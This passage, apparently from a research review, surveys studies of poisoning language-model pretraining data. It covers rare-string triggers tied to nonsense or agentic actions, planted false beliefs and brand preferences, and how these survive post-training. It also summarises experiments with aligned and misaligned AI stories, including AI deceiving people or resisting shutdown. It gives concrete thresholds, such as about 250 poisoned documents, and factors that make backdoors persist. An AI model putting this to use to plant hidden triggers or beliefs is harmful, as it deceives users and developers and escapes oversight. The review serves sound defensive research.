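| Full fine-tuning | 12.9% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 36.4 | 2.05 |
| Adapters | 6.7% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 35.1 | 1.72 |
| Last layer only | 4.6% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 32.6 | 4.67 |

When only its last layer was trained, BART copied longer passages from the article, which left less room for invented details. Copying can't explain the result for adapters, because the model trained with them copied less than the fully fine-tuned one and still made about half as many mistakes. The fine-tuning data may also play a part. Ladhak and colleagues note that models trained on this news collection often add unsupported facts. Full fine-tuning may make a model more prone to this, and its existing associations may then determine what it adds.

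Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the choice of fine-tuning method changes the number of mistakes but not their distribution. Asian names remained the worst affected, but the ratio of mistakes on Asian names to mistakes on European names ranged from 1.6 with adapters to 3.8 when only the last layer was fine-tuned. The researchers also planted no spurious features in the pretraining data, so the link they report between pretraining and mistakes is a correlation.

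Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, similarly found that full fine-tuning amplified models' political bias more than adapters did when the models summarized political tweets. However, methods that train few weights, such as adapters, needed fine-tuning data on a wide range of topics.

### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

Tice and colleagues ran full pretraining to test whether a language model behaves worse because of training on so much text about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be shut down. They used 6.9-billion-parameter models and 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI system faced a high-stakes choice.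 The AI system acted as its developers would want (aligned) in one model's documents and against their wishes (misaligned) in the other's.

They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training, the instruction and preference training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

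| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned stories added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned stories added | 9% | 6% |

The new situations are the better test, because a model could do well on the others by remembering the stories. The aligned stories had a large effect on them, and the misaligned stories had none.

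All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned stories chose the misaligned option 9% of the time in the situations from the documents, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text, so the effect of the aligned stories survived post-training. The model trained with misaligned stories also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, which was the reverse of the intended effect.

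Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. If so, part of the benefit of the aligned stories could come from training on such dilemmas at all, rather than from the good example. Whether the stories showed good or bad behaviour still mattered, because the model trained on aligned stories remained the least misaligned.

Post-training may also have been a weak test of whether the bias survives. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests and hardly covered deception or power-seeking, so it was close to feature-free for these last two behaviours.

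The timing results help show whether continued pretraining is a fair substitute for pretraining from scratch. Adding 500 million tokens of aligned stories in the last 1% of training led to 15.2% misaligned answers after post-training, while adding about ten times as many throughout training led to 13.2%. Adding misaligned stories late left the model more misaligned after post-training, so late text can have a lasting effect. However, Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run per condition, so the smaller differences may be chance.

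### A few examples that contradict the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the fine-tuning data do address the planted behaviour. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had less work, or pick the cheapest crew. They continued the pretraining of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks of one kind or the other.

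After each model had general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples gave no reason to prefer either principle. When the two later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the price model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the price model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. By the gradient formula, the 164 exceptions probably contribute most of the gradient, because the model already answers the other 8,028 examples correctly. Both planted preferences weakened in a version closer to balanced data, where 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured the price.

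Fine-tuning changed what the charter model did with the documents, but asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change. It could still recall the rules, and its answers still ranked them above profit, about as often as before.

The training method also mattered. In a smaller model, Gemma-4-26B, supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments left the charter version 34 points more likely than a control to follow the charter. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of showing them to the model, the difference was 8 points when the model answered without reasoning first. Most of these results come from a single training run. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which the effects of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but also work at OpenAI in which they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason.

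## Rare triggers in the pretraining text of large language models

A few counterexamples can greatly weaken a planted preference, but they are unlikely to turn up by chance if the planted feature is a string of characters that almost nobody writes. Several groups have planted such strings in pretraining text, each tied to a fixed response such as nonsense, and tested whether the response survives later training.

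Like the yellow square, a rare string is easy to detect, add or remove. Post-training data almost never contain it, so by the linear argument, post-training should change the model's response to it very little.

In the image experiments, the planted link connects a feature to a label, and transfer to a new task usually discards the layer that held the label. A language model keeps its vocabulary and output layer through post-training, so the whole link can survive. But this link connects a trigger to a behaviour, and developers can sometimes train against a behaviour without knowing what triggers it.

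Security researchers call the planted documents "poisoned". In these studies, the success rate is usually how often the model gives the planted response when the prompt contains the trigger.

### Nonsense that survived post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained language models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which was planted. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe conversations and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Neither of these later stages used planted text. Control models had the same training without any planted text.

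One trigger made the models write nonsense. The researchers counted an answer as nonsense if another language model gave its average token a probability of less than about 1%. After post-training, the trigger produced nonsense on up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, these models' answers were as predictable as the control models', so ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem.

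Zhang and colleagues repeated this test with less planted text. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000. They report no clear effect at 0.0001%.

The researchers also planted false or one-sided beliefs, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that one printer brand is better than another. These beliefs needed no trigger, so they could affect anyone who asked about the subject. After post-training, the models still favoured the planted answers more than the control models did, even when the questions were reworded. An attempt to change the models' safety behaviour had no measurable effect after post-training.

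### Number of documents or share of the text

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so each tenfold cut in the share of planted text also cut its quantity tenfold. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the share or the quantity matters.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their proportion by planting the same number in datasets of different sizes. They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At the standard 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 documents in which nonsense followed a trigger.

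A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the pretraining text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. If their share of the text determined the outcome, the effect should have been much weaker in the largest models.

Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden any weakening of the trigger caused by the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues partly checked this by training the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and twice the standard amount of text. The share of planted text then varied fourfold at each model size, and the trigger still worked about equally well. This comparison is less confounded than the one across model sizes, but it covers a much narrower range of shares.

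The linear argument may explain why the number of documents matters more. Each planted document strengthens the link between the string and the response. Clean documents don't contain the string, so they barely change that link. Clean pretraining text would then fail to dilute a trigger for the same reason that clean fine-tuning data fail to remove it.

The two papers roughly agree on how much text is needed. The threshold lies between 100,000 and 1 million planted tokens in Zhang and colleagues' paper, and between about 168,000 and 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' paper. The comparison is loose because the documents differed and only Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after post-training.

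Planted preferences without a trigger show a similar pattern. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text favouring one company over a competitor. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% planted text received about 260,000 planted tokens, and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% received about 284,000. Before post-training, the planted text raised the preference for the favoured company by 9.5 percentage points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger. The effects were similar despite a tenfold difference in the share of planted text, but the models also differed about tenfold in size.

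### Where the number is not enough

Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, limits the finding to simple triggers with low-stakes responses. Even for these triggers, success depends on more than the number of planted documents. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they put more planted examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the switch. They suggest that the number of training steps containing planted text matters, since each batch produces only one step, however many planted examples it contains.

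The share of corrupted text can also matter when the harm is not tied to a trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that the damage to a model's general ability to predict clean text approximately followed a power law in the share of corrupted tokens. Clean text probably helps because it trains the same general skills that corrupted text damages.

Adding clean data during fine-tuning can even strengthen a planted effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found this in two settings by adding a trigger and varying the amount of clean data. This may be because a model trained only on planted examples can ignore the trigger and give the planted response to everything. Clean examples penalize that, so the model can only use the trigger to tell when to give the response. The paper also cites an earlier study of preference training in which planted examples failed to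 create a general trigger when they made up less than about 5% of the data.

These results make it risky to apply the figure of 250 documents to other behaviours or stages of training. The image experiments help little here, because Salman and colleagues did not vary the number and share of yellow squares separately.

### Continued pretraining and simulated alignment

Souly and colleagues also continued pretraining on clean text and found that the German trigger's success rate fell slowly. In one test, they trained on five batches made up entirely of planted examples, about 5,000 in all, near the end of Pythia's original schedule, then finished the schedule on clean text. The decline was approximately logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much training as the last.

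Clean pretraining also made the trigger more precise. Just after planting, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. This mostly stopped during clean pretraining, well before the real trigger lost its effect. After that, a developer who tried similar strings would have been less likely to discover the trigger.

How quickly the triggers faded depended on how the researchers had mixed planted and clean text. They compared three mixtures that had all produced success rates near 100%. One trigger faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A high success rate immediately after planting therefore does not reliably predict how long a trigger will last.

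Post-training had a much larger effect. German answers stood in for bad behaviour, so Souly and colleagues created "simulated alignment" data from 2,000 German questions with English answers. Fine-tuning Pythia-6.9B on these for 250 steps brought the trigger's success rate near zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. In GPT-3.5-turbo, where they had planted the trigger by fine-tuning, 100 examples cut the success rate to below 30% but did not eliminate it.

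### Why one trigger survived and the other did not

The outcomes probably differ more because of what the later data taught than because of how much of it there was. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary conversations and preference pairs, in which none of the answers were nonsense. The models already answered sensibly when the trigger was absent, so training on these data had almost no error to correct.

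The simulated alignment data trained the model directly against the planted behaviour, even though no example contained the trigger. A model that tends to answer German questions in German makes a large error on every one of these examples.

An invented linear model shows how this can disable a trigger without erasing it. Let the score for answering in German be

score = 6 × trigger + 7 × German question − 4

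where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. An English prompt with the trigger scores 2, which the logistic function turns into an 88% chance of a German answer. A German question without the trigger scores 3, or 95%.

Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers then lowers the weight on "German question" and the constant by the same amount at each step. If both fall by 4, a German question scores −5 and almost always gets an English answer. An English prompt with the trigger scores 6 − 8 = −2, and its chance of a German answer drops to 12%. The weight on the trigger is still 6. A success rate near zero therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning has removed the association between the string and German answers, and later training that made German answers more likely in general could bring the effect back.

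Zhang and colleagues' safety-directed effect may have faded for the same reason, since their post-training included examples of safe behaviour. Nonsense responses may be unusually likely to persist because post-training rarely has any nonsense to correct.

Other differences could have contributed. Zhang and colleagues spread their planted text throughout pretraining, whereas Souly and colleagues added theirs to a partly trained model over a short period. Zhang and colleagues also wrote most of their planted text as conversations, which is how people use the finished model. To separate these explanations, researchers could put the nonsense and German triggers in identical models and give both the same post-training.

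Souly and colleagues did not post-train the 72 models they had trained to produce nonsense after a trigger, and they write that their work leaves open whether such triggers survive realistic safety training. Their result for 250 documents therefore applies to what a model learns in pretraining. The removal in Pythia involved a different response and much more planted text.

### Longer post-training in 2026

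Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% planted text. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that carry out computer tasks. One trigger was a rare string, and the other was a kind of ordinary text that could appear naturally in a user's request.

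The table shows how often the planted response appeared after all this training. The first two columns of results give the share of prompts for which the response appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, and the last two give the share of single attempts in which it appeared. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Parameters | Rare string, 32 attempts | Ordinary text, 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt | Ordinary text, single attempt |
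|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 50.9% |

Models trained without the planted text never gave the response, so the planted effect survived a longer sequence of post-training than Zhang and colleagues had used. The effect was weak for the rare string, with even the largest model giving the planted response in less than 2% of single attempts.

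The ordinary text appeared in requests where the planted response was less out of place, while the rare string came with unrelated tasks, so the gap between the triggers doesn't show that rare strings are inherently weaker. The writing style of the planted documents also mattered a great deal, and neither their number nor their share of the text captures this. With the ordinary trigger, the same share of planted text and the same model size, success over 32 attempts was 92.7% for one style and 3.2% for another.

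Hu and colleagues also reduced the rare trigger's share of the text to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, in a single 4-billion-parameter model. After post-training, the model gave the planted response at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. This effect was much weaker than in Souly and colleagues' models, which reliably produced nonsense with a tenth as many documents (250). However, Hu and colleagues planted a more complicated response and measured it after post-training.

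Supervised fine-tuning made the planted response more common. For the rare string in the largest model, success over 32 attempts rose from 0.4% after pretraining to 13.1% after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model had not learned the conversation format used in the test, so the test could barely detect what it had learned about the trigger. A test right after pretraining would have suggested little risk. The increase also makes it impossible to tell from these figures how much of the underlying link fine-tuning removed.

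The success rate then changed little, to 13.8% after DPO and 10.5% after reinforcement learning. Both stages were short, which weakens this as evidence of durability. The settings imply about 11,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, but only about 220 of DPO, at a fortieth of the supervised learning rate, and about 60 of reinforcement learning.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found a similar difference between stages. They planted a trigger in three existing models by fine-tuning, not pretraining, and it initially worked on every test prompt. After 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning, its success rate was 8%, 20% and 7% in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, it was 7%, 20% and 8%. There were only 100 test prompts, so the two rates that changed differ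 by one prompt each.

More supervised fine-tuning on the same data reduced the success rate further in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not bring it to zero. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger at the start of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, and 100,000 clean examples then brought its success rate near zero. The amount of clean training therefore matters, but 250 steps that opposed the German response worked about as well as far longer training on data that did not oppose it.

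Reinforcement learning may not remove a trigger's effect, because its tasks don't contain the trigger string. The model never gives the planted response during training, so the reward can't discourage it. Reinforcement learning removed most of the planted preference in Baines and colleagues' smaller model, at least without written reasoning, but in that case the planted documents were about the same decisions that the model was practising.

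### Larger models

Hu and colleagues' results suggest that larger models keep triggers better. All three sizes were trained on the same planted text, so neither its quantity nor its share of the training data can explain the increase. But results varied widely between training runs. For the ordinary trigger in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, success over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite for their planted company preferences. After pretraining with 0.1% planted text, they fine-tuned every model on the same clean conversations. The table shows how much the planted text raised the preference for the favoured company, compared with a control of the same size.

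| Parameters | Before fine-tuning (points) | After fine-tuning (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The difference may arise because a preference between companies has no trigger. A larger model may be better at storing a rare string and its response separately from everything else, where clean data don't disturb them. The preference isn't stored separately in this way, and fine-tuning on conversations can change how the model answers questions about the companies.

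The variety of the planted text may matter too. Graf and colleagues' text was far less varied than Hu and colleagues' documents, since it was drawn from only 40 short examples for each pair of companies. At the 0.1% rate, the models must have seen each example more than a thousand times. Larger models may have memorized the wording without forming a preference that carried over to the assistant's answers.

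Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes than Hu and colleagues and saw no clear pattern with size for nonsense or beliefs. Only a trigger that made models repeat their prompts worked better in larger models. The nonsense trigger worked almost every time, so size could make little difference. Among the models in these studies that were pretrained on planted text and then post-trained, the largest had 7 billion parameters. Today's leading models are much larger and go through far more post-training, so the trend could differ in them.
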